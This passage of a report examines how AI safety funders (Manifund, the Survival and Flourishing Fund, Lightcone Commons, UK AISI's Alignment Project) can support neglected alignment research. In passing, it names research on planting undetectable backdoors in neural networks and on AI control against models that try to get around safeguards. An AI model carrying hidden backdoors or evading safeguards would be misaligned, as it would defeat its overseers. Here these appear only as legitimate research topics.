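Caleb Parikh, who led the fund at the end, gave several reasons for closing it. When the fund started, few others made grants in AI safety, but by 2026 several funders had programs that handled many applications. Its managers had always worked part-time, spending most of their week on research or running organizations. Parikh and his colleagues now thought they could do more good by spending the hours they gave the fund on other work. Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a larger pooled funding round.

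Parikh also thought the field needed more people who notice important things that others have underrated, and that full-time grantmaking was a poor way to become one of these people. He doubted that the field's main shortage was time to read applications.

Legal work was another burden. Many of the grants that most excited Parikh were for individuals, for-profit companies or work close to politics. These unusual grants took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity responsible for EA Funds. Parikh found that he was adjusting his choice of grants to what the charity could handle. He thought its caution was reasonable but no longer wanted to work within it.

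This reason matters most for disfavored directions, because many of their researchers are individuals without an institution. A funder who wants to support them needs a lawyer or sponsor familiar with grants to individuals, and should find one before inviting applications.

The managers kept control of up to three-quarters of the remaining money and planned to give most of it out through Lightcone Commons. They also moved pending applications there when the applicants agreed. The rest of the money went to the Transformative AI Fund, a new fund with a new team. The managers retired the old name because they thought the fund's reputation reflected the judgment of particular people, and the new team had not yet earned that reputation.

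### The Transformative AI Fund

The new fund started with about $1 million, enough for 23 grants of its predecessor's average size, and is trying to raise several times more. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, it always accepts applications, and its grants are usually no more than $150,000 and rarely above $300,000. Its full-time head, Lowe Lundin, previously ran AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. Parikh advises the fund, which was hiring one full-time associate when it launched.

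EA Funds argues that many early-stage funders decide what should exist and then look for someone to build it, which works for ideas the funder already has. Open applications can also bring in projects that nobody thought to ask for, and the fund expects a meaningful share of its best grants to come from these.

That argument is strongest for ideas the funder has never heard of. Often the funder has already heard of a disfavored direction and was not impressed. An open application form gets the proposal read, but someone must still be willing to fund work they would rank low.

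EA Funds also argues that small early grants lead more people to try to start something, since months of uncertain fundraising are unattractive compared with a safe job. A first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a pilot happens. The emphasis on new organizations may suit a research direction that is ready for a team. It is less clearly suited to a lone theorist who needs two years of uninterrupted work, though individuals can apply.

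The fund launched in August without promising a reply time. It plans to publish quarterly reports on its grants and reply times and expects the first by the end of 2026. Giving What We Can advises donors, and its *Effective Altruism Funds* lists the fund but does not yet recommend it, because the organization has not evaluated it.

### What small grants have achieved

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) reviews grants from two of the fund's early years. Sempere used public information and mostly did not contact anyone, because interviews would have made the review much more expensive. Many grantees had little presence online, so when he found no results, he couldn't tell whether there were none or they hadn't been posted. This problem is worse for theoretical research, which can go years without a result. The review also predates most of the fund's grants.

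When Bergal stepped down as chair in 2023, she named some grants she considered great, including Kosoy's and one to MATS, a program that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. But she had run the fund and was picking out its successes.

The best evidence on small exploratory grants comes from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). From 1990 to 2006, its Small Grants for Exploratory Research program let staff fund risky ideas without outside peer review. Researchers usually discussed an idea with an NSF program officer, then sent a proposal of a few pages. Grants could last up to two years and were at first limited to $200,000. In *Evaluating transformative research programmes*, Wagner and Alexander (2013) counted 4,972 awards totaling $284 million. They put the average at about $54,000, although their totals imply $57,000.

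They surveyed the recipients, and 80% replied. Two-thirds had based a regular, peer-reviewed proposal on their results or planned to. Of those known to have submitted one, 73% had won a grant and 9% were still waiting. These figures imply that about 40% of all respondents had already moved on to regular funding.

Wagner and Alexander linked transformative results to more than 10% of the grants. They had expected significant outcomes from about 10% and spectacular ones from only 1%. But they judged success from citations, interviews, survey answers and comments from NSF staff, some of whom had approved the grants themselves. They had no control group and thought a valid one was impossible. The evaluation makes a good case that small grants without peer review can pay for excellent science, but it can't show how much of that science would have happened anyway.

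Staff used the program cautiously. They were allowed to spend up to 5% of the agency's budget on it, but a 2001 review found they were spending about 0.6%. Only a quarter of surveyed recipients said an extremely important reason for applying was how a review panel would likely react to a risky, new or unorthodox idea. Wagner and Alexander suspected that the success rate was so high because officers still preferred safe projects, and that the agency may not have rewarded officers who took risks. A funder who wants staff to support disfavored work probably has to do more than allow it.

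In one case that closely fits the idea of option value, a researcher used a grant to study computing with DNA. He did not pursue his findings, but other scientists built a new research community around them.

However, the grants did little to train newcomers. NSF staff and recipients said the grants were too short for a researcher to both find students and finish the project. This is a serious weakness for small bets, especially those on independent researchers, who may have no other money to train anyone.

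### Gaps, slow replies and reliance on a few people

From January 2022 to April 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund's median reply time was 29 days. The average over its whole history was 54 days, raised by some very long waits. Someone with a six-month grant who allows two months for a reply has to apply again with only four months of work to show, and has no income if the reply comes after the grant ends.

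Gaps between grants can make a small bet fail even if every grant is large enough. Suppose a researcher has a one-in-five chance of taking another job each time a grant runs out. Four consecutive six-month grants have three gaps between them, so the chance that she is still working on the direction in the final six months is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A single two-year grant would cost the same and avoid the gaps, but the funder couldn't stop early.

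The waiting got worse in mid-2023, when the fund, unsure of future donations, put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants it wanted to make. One person who had applied at the end of April wrote that the fund had not answered two emails over four months. The fund apologized and said it had missed them.

Bergal blamed the delays largely on the fund's structure. Most managers worked on it three to ten hours a week alongside demanding jobs, and few stayed long. She said the fund had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". As the number of applications grew, one manager usually assessed each application alone and Bergal checked the decision, which made her a bottleneck.

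So few people look at each proposal that a direction's funding can depend on one evaluator's taste. Turner needed a manager willing to fund work despite disagreeing with it, and another manager might have refused. A former manager also complained that the money moved mainly within existing social circles, with little supervision. This may have helped disfavored researchers who knew the managers, but it would have hurt equally good ones who didn't.

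Full-time staff would probably help a funder reply to applicants faster. The Good Science Project, which works on reforming science funding, has proposed that US agencies appoint program managers whose only job is to make small, fast grants. But a full-time grantmaker has less time for research and may find it harder to judge strange technical work. The Transformative AI Fund could reduce this problem by paying outside specialists, including at least one who doesn't share the applicant's views, to review the proposals its staff find hardest to follow.

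### Whether newcomers need mentors

Grants to individuals don't come with an office or colleagues, and a beginner can spend six months on a problem that an experienced researcher would have needed only an afternoon to recognize as hopeless. In a 2024 online discussion, one of the people running MATS, who also made grants through Manifund, was not convinced that it was a good idea to pay talented young researchers for one to three years, no questions asked, if they had no mentors and no way to tell whether their work was any good.

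Critics in the same discussion replied that mentors pull newcomers toward established directions. One asked readers to imagine a field with 10,000 people studying the inner workings of neural networks and ten working on agent foundations. Most of the jobs, money and ideas for further work would be in the larger group, whether or not it had the better approach. A training program that met the field's demand for researchers would send almost everyone there. Funders of independent researchers had told MATS that they preferred proposals in a few existing directions to many speculative new ones.

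A PhD offers several years of secure funding, but a student who needs publications and a supervisor's approval also has good reasons to choose a safer topic. One critic looked at a list of professors interested in AI safety and guessed that only one or two of the dozen or so he knew anything about would happily support a truly exploratory student.

As critics argue, ordinary mentoring would probably draw people away from disfavored directions, but leaving beginners alone is a poor solution. Refine was a program that tried to help newcomers develop new alignment ideas. Even someone who defended it thought it was too short, and he expected most successes in such a program to be variations on existing ideas.

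It would be better to pay for mentoring by someone who already works in the disfavored direction, as the Long-Term Future Fund did when it paid for Wentworth's apprentice. The apprentice gets regular criticism, and the direction gains a second person who knows the work. If a direction has only one capable mentor, some of the money should pay that person for time spent teaching, since that time would otherwise come out of their research.

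Some research directions have nobody able or willing to teach them. A funder could then look for an experienced researcher from a neighboring field, who needs less supervision. Several of the transformative NSF projects came from mid-career scientists who were changing direction. One had long studied honeybees and wanted to test whether gene activity in their brains affected their behavior. He had no access to the necessary technology and no existing theory to support the idea, so he spent part of his grant learning the methods from geneticists. His work helped found a new field, sociogenomics.

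## Budgets delegated to individual evaluators

Alex Turner got his grants because one manager at the Long-Term Future Fund was willing to fund work he disagreed with. A funder can rely less on such luck by giving several people their own budgets and letting each spend without the others' consent.

Suppose five evaluators read a proposal in a disfavored research direction, and each has a 10% chance of liking it enough to fund it. If they sit on a committee that needs three votes, the proposal has less than a 1% chance of being funded. If each evaluator has a separate budget, the proposal needs only one of them, and its chance is 41%.

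That figure assumes the five evaluators judge independently. If they all had the same taste, they would accept or reject the proposal together, and its chance of being funded would be 10% under either system. So delegation helps a disfavored direction only to the extent that the evaluators' judgments differ.

Delegating budgets also helps bad proposals get funded. If five evaluators each have an independent 10% chance of overrating a worthless proposal, it has a 41% chance of being funded, and the evaluator who funds it may well be the one who overrated it most. With a small research grant the loss is mostly the money, so delegation suits small bets better than $20 million ones.

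### Regranting at Manifund

Manifund has run a regranting program for AI safety since 2023. It picks people who work in the field, called regrantors, and in 2025 gave each a budget of at least $100,000. It looks for people who have spotted good projects early, have time to find more, and know areas of the field that the big funders don't. It mostly avoids professional grantmakers, since they can already get money to projects they like. Donors can nominate a regrantor or add to the budget of one they trust, and Manifund asks large donors for an extra 5% toward its costs.

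A regrantor can approach a researcher directly or choose from the proposals on Manifund's site. Nobody else has to think the project is good, although Manifund has to approve the grant before paying. The money can arrive less than a week after the regrantor recommends it. Regrantors usually explain their grants in public comments, which later funders can read.

According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects by July 2026. The grants totaled $5.1 million and averaged about $15,000.

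The program's 2025 cycle ran from April 2025 to June 2026, with 146 grants totaling $2.0 million. Ten appear from their titles to have gone to disfavored alignment directions.

| Project | Regrantors | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal research and interventions | Thomas Larsen, Lauren Mangla, Ryan Kidd | $80,000 |
| Synthesizing Standalone World-Models | Thomas Larsen | $40,000 |
| PIBBSS | Gavin Leech | $25,000 |
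| Groundless Alignment Residency | Richard Ngo | $15,000 |
| Virtue-Ethical Rationality and Training Dynamics | Gavin Leech | $10,000 |
| Ambitious AI Alignment Seminar | Richard Ngo | $5,000 |
| Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars | Ryan Kidd | $2,000 |

These grants add up to $177,000, about 9% of the money. Titles are a rough guide, and some of the choices are debatable. Acausal research, which studies how AI systems should treat agents they can reason about but never contact, is arguably a separate field, and PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) supports researchers in several directions. Another seven grants, worth about $63,000, went to projects that are hard to place, such as one on aligning AI with the interests of nonhumans. Including them raises the share to 12%.

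The largest recipient was Forethought, a group that studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligence. It got $365,000 from five regrantors, about twice as much as all the projects in the table combined. Regrantors have wide freedom to back disfavored alignment research, but most spent their money on other things.

Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, supplied $80,000 of the $177,000. That was about four-fifths of what he gave in the period. If Manifund had given his budget to someone with more conventional research tastes, these directions would have received little more than half as much.

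The grants are also small. Of the 146, 82 were under $10,000, enough to pay for a conference trip or some computing time but not to support a researcher for long. A project can combine several regrants, as the acausal research team did with four. But a $100,000 grant, the best size in the earlier invented example, would use up a regrantor's entire starting budget.

Manifund cites some small, early grants that seem to have mattered a great deal. Its favorite is the first funding for Timaeus. In another case, Joel Becker paid Rob Long $7,200 to spend five weeks researching AI consciousness when he would otherwise have been applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million. Manifund picked these successes while raising money, so they are weak evidence of how often regrants work out.

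### Speculation grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round takes six to eight months, which is too long for someone about to run out of money. In 2022 the fund gave about 20 volunteers a combined $4 million to grant more quickly, according to its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. By February 2025 about 40 of these "Speculators" had roughly $20 million between them, according to a copy of the fund's page in Longterm Wiki's *Speculation Grants (Survival and Flourishing Fund)*. Jaan Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses the Speculators.

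Applicants use one form to request an early grant and enter the next main round. Any single Speculator can then approve the early grant, in principle within a week. Most organizations receive the money within a month of approval. Independent researchers can apply only if they already have a fiscal sponsor.

The early grant is also the normal way into the main round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees consideration only to applicants who have one, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds came from such applicants. The main round's evaluators, called recommenders, can add other applications. A disfavored project therefore usually has to convince one Speculator and then one recommender.

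An early grant counts toward the amount the round recommends. If a project has already received $50,000 and the round recommends $200,000, it gets another $150,000. If the round recommends only $20,000, the project keeps the $50,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) then increases a Speculator's budget if their grants were valued highly in the main round and reduces it if they weren't. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* calls this step settling "impact futures".

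This rewards Speculators for guessing what the recommenders will like a few months later, which may have little to do with whether the research succeeds. Someone who keeps backing a direction that no recommender values will run out of money, even if that direction succeeds ten years later. Speculators also have a weaker incentive to back long shots, because they can't lose more than their budget, and someone who has nearly spent it has little reason to be cautious.

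Speculators sometimes pay more than the round would have. In 2025 the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute received $235,000 early, and the recommenders later recommended $85,000 for it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists seven such recipients, who together got $590,000 more than the round recommended for them. These figures leave out any early grants to projects for which the round recommended nothing, so they understate how often speculators and recommenders disagreed.

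### How the S-Process divides the money

Each recommender in the main round writes a marginal value function for each application, which gives the value of the next dollar at every level of funding. The first $50,000 for a two-person team might be worth a lot because it keeps them working, while the third $50,000 might be worth much less. The funder writes similar functions for the recommenders, based on how much it values having each one allocate the next dollar.

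Software then distributes the money in small steps, with the recommenders taking turns. On each turn, it gives the next slice of the recommender's budget to the application where he or she values additional money most. That value falls as an application receives more, so the money eventually starts going to other applications. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their functions until the last meeting. The funder can still change the final amounts.

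The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) designed this system to favor projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund. For an example of how this differs from averaging, suppose a funder has $1 million and decides to let recommender A allocate 70% of it and recommender B 30%. Six projects ask for $200,000 each, so the money covers five. The scores are out of 10, and the average gives A's score a weight of 70%.

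| Project | A's score | B's score | Weighted average | Separate budgets | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 8.4 | funded | funded |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 7.4 | funded | funded |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 6.4 | funded | funded |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 5.4 | funded | funded |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.4 | nothing | funded |
| 6 | 1 | 10 | 3.7 | funded | nothing |

With separate budgets, B spends $200,000 on project 6 and puts the other $100,000 toward project 1. A's $700,000 pays for the rest of project 1 and all of projects 2, 3 and 4. A thinks project 6 is the worst project but can't stop B from funding it.

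Averaging replaces project 6 with project 5, which B ranks last and A ranks second to last. Neither is excited about project 5, but its average is higher because neither dislikes it as much as A dislikes project 6.

B's budget has to be large enough to sustain a project, though. If B controlled only $50,000, project 6 would get at most that much, which might be too little to keep anyone working on it.

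### What happened in the 2025 round

The 2025 round had twelve recommenders, with six in a Main Track and three each in tracks for freedom and fairness. The organizers also added an artificial recommender, which averaged the functions of all twelve and controlled $3.58 million of the $34.33 million total. The round therefore allows a partial comparison between averaging and separate budgets.

The table gives the recommendations for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), PIBBSS, and six recipients that work mainly on agent foundations or closely related theory: the Agent Foundations Field Network, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, the Eisenstat Research Program, and the researchers David Lorell, James Payor and John Wentworth.

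| Recipient | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Artificial average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Six agent foundations recipients | $634,000 | $691,000 | $0 | $342,000 |

MIRI and PIBBSS look like project 6, since they received over $1 million each from a few recommenders and nothing from the average. This isn't a clean test, though, because only about a tenth of the money was allocated by the average, and everyone valued further funding for a project less once the Freedom Track had allocated $1 million to it.

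The agent foundations row is more surprising. Under the artificial average, the six got about 10% of the money, while the human recommenders gave them about 4%. Averaging did not hurt agent foundations here, probably because these recommenders did not disfavor it much. Two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, came from MIRI, which has worked on agent foundations for years. The choice of evaluators may matter more to a disfavored direction than the method of combining their views.

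The six recipients were due a total of $1.67 million, over nine times what Manifund's regrantors gave to all the disfavored projects in the earlier table. Payor was also due $266,000 in 2023 from Lightspeed Grants, a related program, so the system can support the same researcher more than once.

A large recommendation is not always a large grant. Applicants could improve their standing in the round by taking some of their money as a matching pledge, which pays out only as they raise donations elsewhere. Of the $1,014,000 recommended for PIBBSS, $994,000 was a matching pledge, and PIBBSS had until the end of June 2026 to raise the same amount from other donors to receive it all. That condition is hard to meet for a research direction that other donors rate low, and none of the six agent foundations recipients had it.

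Recommenders can publicly disown a recommendation but can't veto it. In 2025, at least two disowned the recommendation to fund Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, but the round's recommendations still included $667,000 for it.

### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka helped develop the software behind the S-Process and in 2026 opened it to more funders. His platform works much like the S-Process. Each evaluator submits a funding order, which is a list of which projects to fund first and how much to give each (Habryka, *Lightcone Commons*, 2026). Funders can submit an order of projects, an order of evaluators they want to defer to, or both.

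When two people want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose A has $700,000 to allocate and would fund a project up to $100,000, while B has $300,000 and would fund it up to $150,000. A pays $70,000 of the first $100,000 and B pays $30,000. B also pays the remaining $50,000.

Habryka dropped the rule that a project normally needs a speculation grant first, which removes one obstacle for disfavored projects. Evaluators don't have to look at every application. Someone who understands singular learning theory could submit a list covering only that field, and a funder could commit a fixed sum to it. Individuals can apply without a fiscal sponsor because the platform will provide one if their work counts as charitable.

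On top of each grant, funders pay 2% of its value to the evaluators who directed the money and 3% to the platform. An evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000. The evaluators' fee pays for work that volunteers may do badly or not at all, but it also gives evaluators a reason to recommend what funders already like.

The first round closed to applications on August 23, 2026, and Habryka expected it to distribute $15–25 million. Recommendations are due around October 23, so the platform has no results yet. He plans a round every three months after that and hopes to move to monthly rounds in 2027.

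### Evaluators from one community

The 41% in the opening example depends on five people judging independently, and the evaluators in these programs often don't. In Manifund's 2025 cycle, well over half of the money went to projects that two or more regrantors supported. Some of this overlap is useful, since a project may need more money than one regrantor can give. But regrantors can read each other's comments, and several of them probably liked the same projects for the same reasons.

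Programs also choose the same evaluators repeatedly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names six recommenders, three of whom returned in 2025. Two of the returning recommenders were in the three-person Freedom Track, whose members allocated $14 million, about 41% of the round, although the organizers had expected them to allocate $2–4 million.

Manifund listed 34 people it would like as regrantors in 2026. Six worked at Anthropic, and many of the others ran or worked for well-known AI safety organizations. Manifund also wanted people with contacts in other fields and countries, but it named only one in that category, a student on leave to work at Constellation, an AI safety research center in Berkeley. It admitted that the list needed more of them.

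Lightspeed Grants, an earlier program related to *Lightcone Commons*, used about five evaluators. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* explains that the organizers chose these evaluators partly because they had applicants and referees in their networks. This makes it easier to check reputations but puts applicants outside those networks at a disadvantage.

People in one community can still disagree a great deal. The evaluators for the first Lightcone Commons round include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who are far more pessimistic about mainstream alignment methods than most researchers at AI companies. Someone in a group like that will probably support agent foundations, but there may be no one who supports a direction rooted in neuroscience or in university research on formal proof.

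The easiest remedy is to bring in an outside evaluator, which both Manifund and Lightcone Commons allow. A funder interested in brain-like AGI could give a neuroscientist $300,000, enough for two or three serious grants, and ask an alignment researcher to explain the field to them. The neuroscientist may be worse at predicting which projects other AI safety funders will like, but that is part of the reason to choose an outsider.

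### Conflicts of interest and part-time judgment

Manifund encourages regrantors to fund projects in their own networks, because other funders are less likely to have heard of those projects. So a regrantor may be a friend, colleague or business partner of the person who gets the money.

Mangla, for example, gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, and disclosed that her employer had been working with it on new projects. Larsen, who had the same employer, declared a conflict of interest over his own $10,000 grant to Lightcone Infrastructure. Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, also runs Lightcone Commons and is one of its evaluators. Lightcone Infrastructure depends on some of the same donors, and $1.3 million of Tallinn's money was recommended for it in 2025.

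When an evaluator wants to fund their employer, an employee or a close collaborator, it seems better to require public disclosure and a second person's approval than to ban the grant. A ban would leave a direction with five researchers almost no informed evaluators. For a very small direction, the second person will probably have to come from a neighboring field.

The evaluators also have little time. Manifund suggests that a regrantor spend at least five hours a month on the work. Habryka expects new evaluators to need at least 40 to 50 hours at the start, then 20 to 30 hours for each later round. An evaluator who spent 50 hours on 500 applications would have six minutes for each, which is enough to recognize a project they already know about but not to understand an unfamiliar mathematical theory.

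Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. Most experts know of a few good projects that others have missed, and they can fund those with little extra work. The argument gets weaker as budgets grow, because after the first few grants the experts have to evaluate strangers, just as professionals do. Manifund has no data comparing part-time regrantors with full-time staff.

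### Funders who wait for one another

Suppose two funders both want a $100,000 project to go ahead, but each would prefer the other to pay. Both wait, and the researcher takes another job. Manifund reports that its donors dislike paying for things that Coefficient Giving would have funded anyway, so donors do have this concern in practice.

One response is for a funder to pledge money on the condition that others contribute too. Tallinn offered $10 million for the first Lightcone Commons round if other funders put in $10 million. When the platform opened, the others had tentatively offered about $14 million, including $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz. Such a pledge gives other donors a reason to join, but nobody would go first if everyone set the same condition.

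When costs are split by budget, a funder pays the same share whether it acts first or last in a round, but it can still gain by hiding its interest in a project. In the six-project example, B could pretend not to care about project 1, leave A to pay for all of it, and spend the $100,000 it saved on something else. Other participants can see funding orders by default, which makes such hiding easier to notice. Every funder must approve its final allocation before the round closes. If funders keep changing their plans in response to one another, Habryka can broker a compromise or remove a funder.

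Researchers may need money immediately in the months between funding rounds. Lightcone Commons lets funders give people budgets for immediate grants, and the next round then repays those budgets. Suppose an early grantor gives a researcher $60,000, and the next round allocates $150,000 to the project. The first $60,000 of that goes back to the grantor's budget, and the researcher gets the other $90,000. The researcher receives $150,000 in total, the same as without the early grant.

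If the round allocates only $40,000, the grantor recovers that amount and loses $20,000. If it allocates nothing, the grantor loses the full $60,000. Repayment therefore protects people who fund popular projects early, but gives much less protection to anyone who funds a disfavored direction that the other evaluators still reject.

Habryka encourages funders to repay part of the cost when a project was nearly selected, which would help a little. A funder who wants someone to keep supporting a disfavored direction could go further by guaranteeing that person's budget for two or three years, regardless of the results of each round.

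## Calls for proposals on neglected approaches

Regrantors and recommenders mostly fund people they already know or who come to them. A funder that wants to reach strangers can publish a call for proposals. A call is worth the effort only when many people could do the work and the funder doesn't know who they are. Brain-like AGI safety has so few researchers that contacting each of them directly would be quicker.

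The main example in alignment is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in July 2025 with money from governments, companies and philanthropists. Open Philanthropy had run a call of similar size that spring. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on emerging technologies, runs a smaller program that awards about $5 million a year.

### Choosing the topics

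The Alignment Project team says it deliberately chose areas "that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists eleven: information theory and cryptography, computational complexity theory, economic theory and game theory, probabilistic methods, learning theory, evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning, cognitive science, interpretability, benchmark design, methods for post-training and elicitation, and AI control.

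The list runs roughly from theory to experiment, and the theoretical topics are much more plausibly neglected than experimental ones such as AI control and interpretability. AI control means building safeguards that still work if a model tries to get around them, and Open Philanthropy had marked tests of such safeguards as a favorite topic only months earlier. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, includes the popular work on sparse coding.

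Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* starred eight of its 21 research areas, marked three with daggers and left ten unmarked. The three with daggers were language models with more transparent designs, conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI, and "new moonshots", meaning entirely new agendas for aligning superintelligence. The two areas under "Trust from first principles" received higher marks. Estimating the chance of rare misbehavior from a model's internal structure was starred, and the theory of why models generalize as they do was unmarked.

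Open Philanthropy also argued that many current safety techniques would probably break down with AI far beyond human level, and that safety would then seem to require a more principled theory. It set a high bar for new agendas even though it thought the existing ones might not be enough. This may be because it expected few good proposals of this kind, or because its staff would have had trouble judging them, since it admitted that its list was biased toward areas its evaluators knew.

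Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* names four "underexplored" approaches: security technologies, automated research and forecasting, safe interaction among many AI systems, and neurotechnology. The last covers brain-computer interfaces, rough emulations of brains, and AI models designed to resemble brains.

The table pairs each of the report's four example directions with the closest topic in each call. The matches are loose because they are based on short descriptions.

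| Direction | Alignment Project | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Foresight Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | economic theory and game theory | new moonshots or conceptual research (both with daggers) | no clear place |
| Singular learning theory | learning theory | theory of how models generalize | no clear place |
| Brain-like AGI safety | cognitive science, perhaps | new moonshots (dagger) | neurotechnology |
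| Guaranteed-safe AI | complexity theory, or guarantees in reinforcement learning | no clear place | security technologies, which include formal verification |

Open Philanthropy required every project to study large language models or offer insights that could plausibly transfer to them, which was a further problem for brain-like AGI safety. The rule makes sense for a funder worried about current systems, but it disadvantages researchers whose main argument is that a different kind of AI may be coming.

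### Problems that outsiders can start on

Few cryptographers will respond to an invitation to "solve alignment" unless it gives them a problem that looks like cryptography. UK AISI therefore organized its agenda by academic discipline and told applicants to go straight to their own field.

Backdoors, hidden behaviors that a model shows only when it receives a secret trigger, are a good example. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and her colleagues showed how to plant undetectable backdoors, but their method needs a neural network with a special algebraic structure. UK AISI's *Research Areas in Information Theory and Cryptography* asks whether a more general method exists. Someone who works on undetectable codes could start on that question without first reading the alignment literature.

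The agenda covers some areas in much more detail than others. It says this mostly reflects what its authors and their collaborators had worked on, which is why many of the alignment questions concern debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a weaker judge can decide who is right. The agenda warns applicants not to take detail as a sign of importance, but a newcomer with two weeks to write a proposal will probably choose a problem that is already clearly described.

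A funder can correct this before launching the call by paying a researcher from a disfavored direction to write that direction's problem statements. A few weeks of the researcher's time would cost far less than one grant, and the statements would remain useful to newcomers even if the call attracted no applicants.

### What it takes to change a scientist's topic

Calls for proposals depend on researchers being willing to change what they study. The best evidence on this comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which mostly funds research on topics scientists choose themselves but also runs targeted calls. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used data on these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change topics. A typical call in the study set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as therapies for opioid abuse or brain tumors in children.

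Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, first measured the effect of winning funding. Winners may be better scientists than losers, so he compared people whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. He reports that winners published more than losers and that their papers were closer to the call's topic. Both effects faded after four to five years.

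To estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction, Myers combined data on how much each call offered, how similar each scientist's earlier work was to the call's goals, and whether the scientist applied. Suppose a scientist ignores a $3 million call on an unfamiliar topic but enters a $2 million call close to her own work. If her chances of winning were similar, the extra million was not enough to make up for the larger change in topic. Myers could estimate this trade-off from many such choices.

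*The Elasticity of Science* reports that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to change her research by 30%, which is more than any common type of NIH grant provides. An earlier version, whose abstract Marginal Revolution posted in 2018, put the price of a "qualitatively small" change at an extra $1 million a year, four times the usual funding. The American Economic Association, which published the final paper, notes that similarity to a scientist's earlier work affected the decision to apply much more than the amount of money did.

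These figures look very bad for the Alignment Project. Its average grant is about £450,000, or $600,000 at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its contribution, and its usual maximum is £1 million. At $4 million per person, the project's whole £27 million would pay for nine people to make a 30% change.

Yet more than 800 applications arrived. One reason may be that theoretical work is easy to redirect. A biomedical scientist who changes topic may need new equipment and staff with different skills, while a game theorist mainly needs time to read. The problems were also grouped by discipline, so applicants could stay closer to their own fields, and they only had to submit a short, non-binding expression of interest.

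Another possible explanation is that many applicants described their existing work as alignment research. Reviewers can test for this by asking what the applicant would work on without the grant. If the answer is nearly the same project, the funder is paying for research that would happen anyway and isn't bringing any new researchers to the neglected approach.

Targeted calls may be a good use of money even though it is expensive to get scientists to change direction. Myers found that unusually productive scientists pursued the NIH's targeted grants, and that this may more than offset the extra cost.

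The fading is a bigger worry for a funder who cares about option value. If a fifth of the 60 Alignment Project grantees were still working on alignment in five years, the fund would have spent £2.25 million, about $3 million, for each person who stayed. The same money would pay one researcher for 20 years at $150,000 a year, the figure in the earlier option value example. This comparison leaves out the value of the 60 projects' research, but it shows how much the call's option value depends on whether grantees keep working on alignment after their grants end.

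Some grantees stay in the field, or at least come back to it. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists the recipients of an earlier Open Philanthropy call, which awarded $16.6 million in April 2022. One recipient, Surya Ganguli of Stanford, is now also an Alignment Project grantee. One case is weak evidence of how often this happens, and a funder could learn much more by checking what everyone on the 2022 list is doing now.

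Myers was also surprised that he knew of no grant meant only to let a scientist change focus. Funders almost always expect papers. An alignment funder could offer an experienced mathematician six months' salary, perhaps $75,000, to learn agent foundations and report on whether any of its open problems looked tractable. Such a grant would suit people like the honeybee researcher who used part of his NSF grant to learn genetics methods.

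### Who can apply

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* welcomes researchers who "may have never considered this topic before". Applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, averaging fewer than two per institution, so a handful of AI safety centers cannot account for most of them.

The formal rules are more restrictive for people without an employer. UK AISI's *How to apply* allows independent teams to apply, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) requires applicants to be affiliated with a university, research body, nonprofit or suitable company. An independent researcher would therefore need a host organization.

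She would also need savings to live on while she waits for payment, because UK AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on agreed milestones, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. A university can easily cover a month's salaries in the meantime. Milestones are also awkward for a theorist who may spend four months discovering that a definition doesn't work, unless the funder agrees in advance that a well-explained failure counts as meeting one.

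Tight schedules cause trouble even for universities. Projects were originally supposed to begin within two weeks of signing the funding agreement. At the institute's webinar, one participant objected that this left no time to recruit anyone and that any delay would shorten the project. UK AISI recommended only 4 to 6 months for projects it funded directly, and 6 to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. A professor who must start immediately and finish in six months will probably assign people already in the lab to a project close to their current work.

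The Foresight Institute funds individuals as well as organizations, and its grants usually range from $10,000 to over $300,000. It pays for some longer or larger projects in installments that depend on progress. A lone researcher working on a disfavored approach would probably find a program like this easier to use than a government fund, though it has much less money.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

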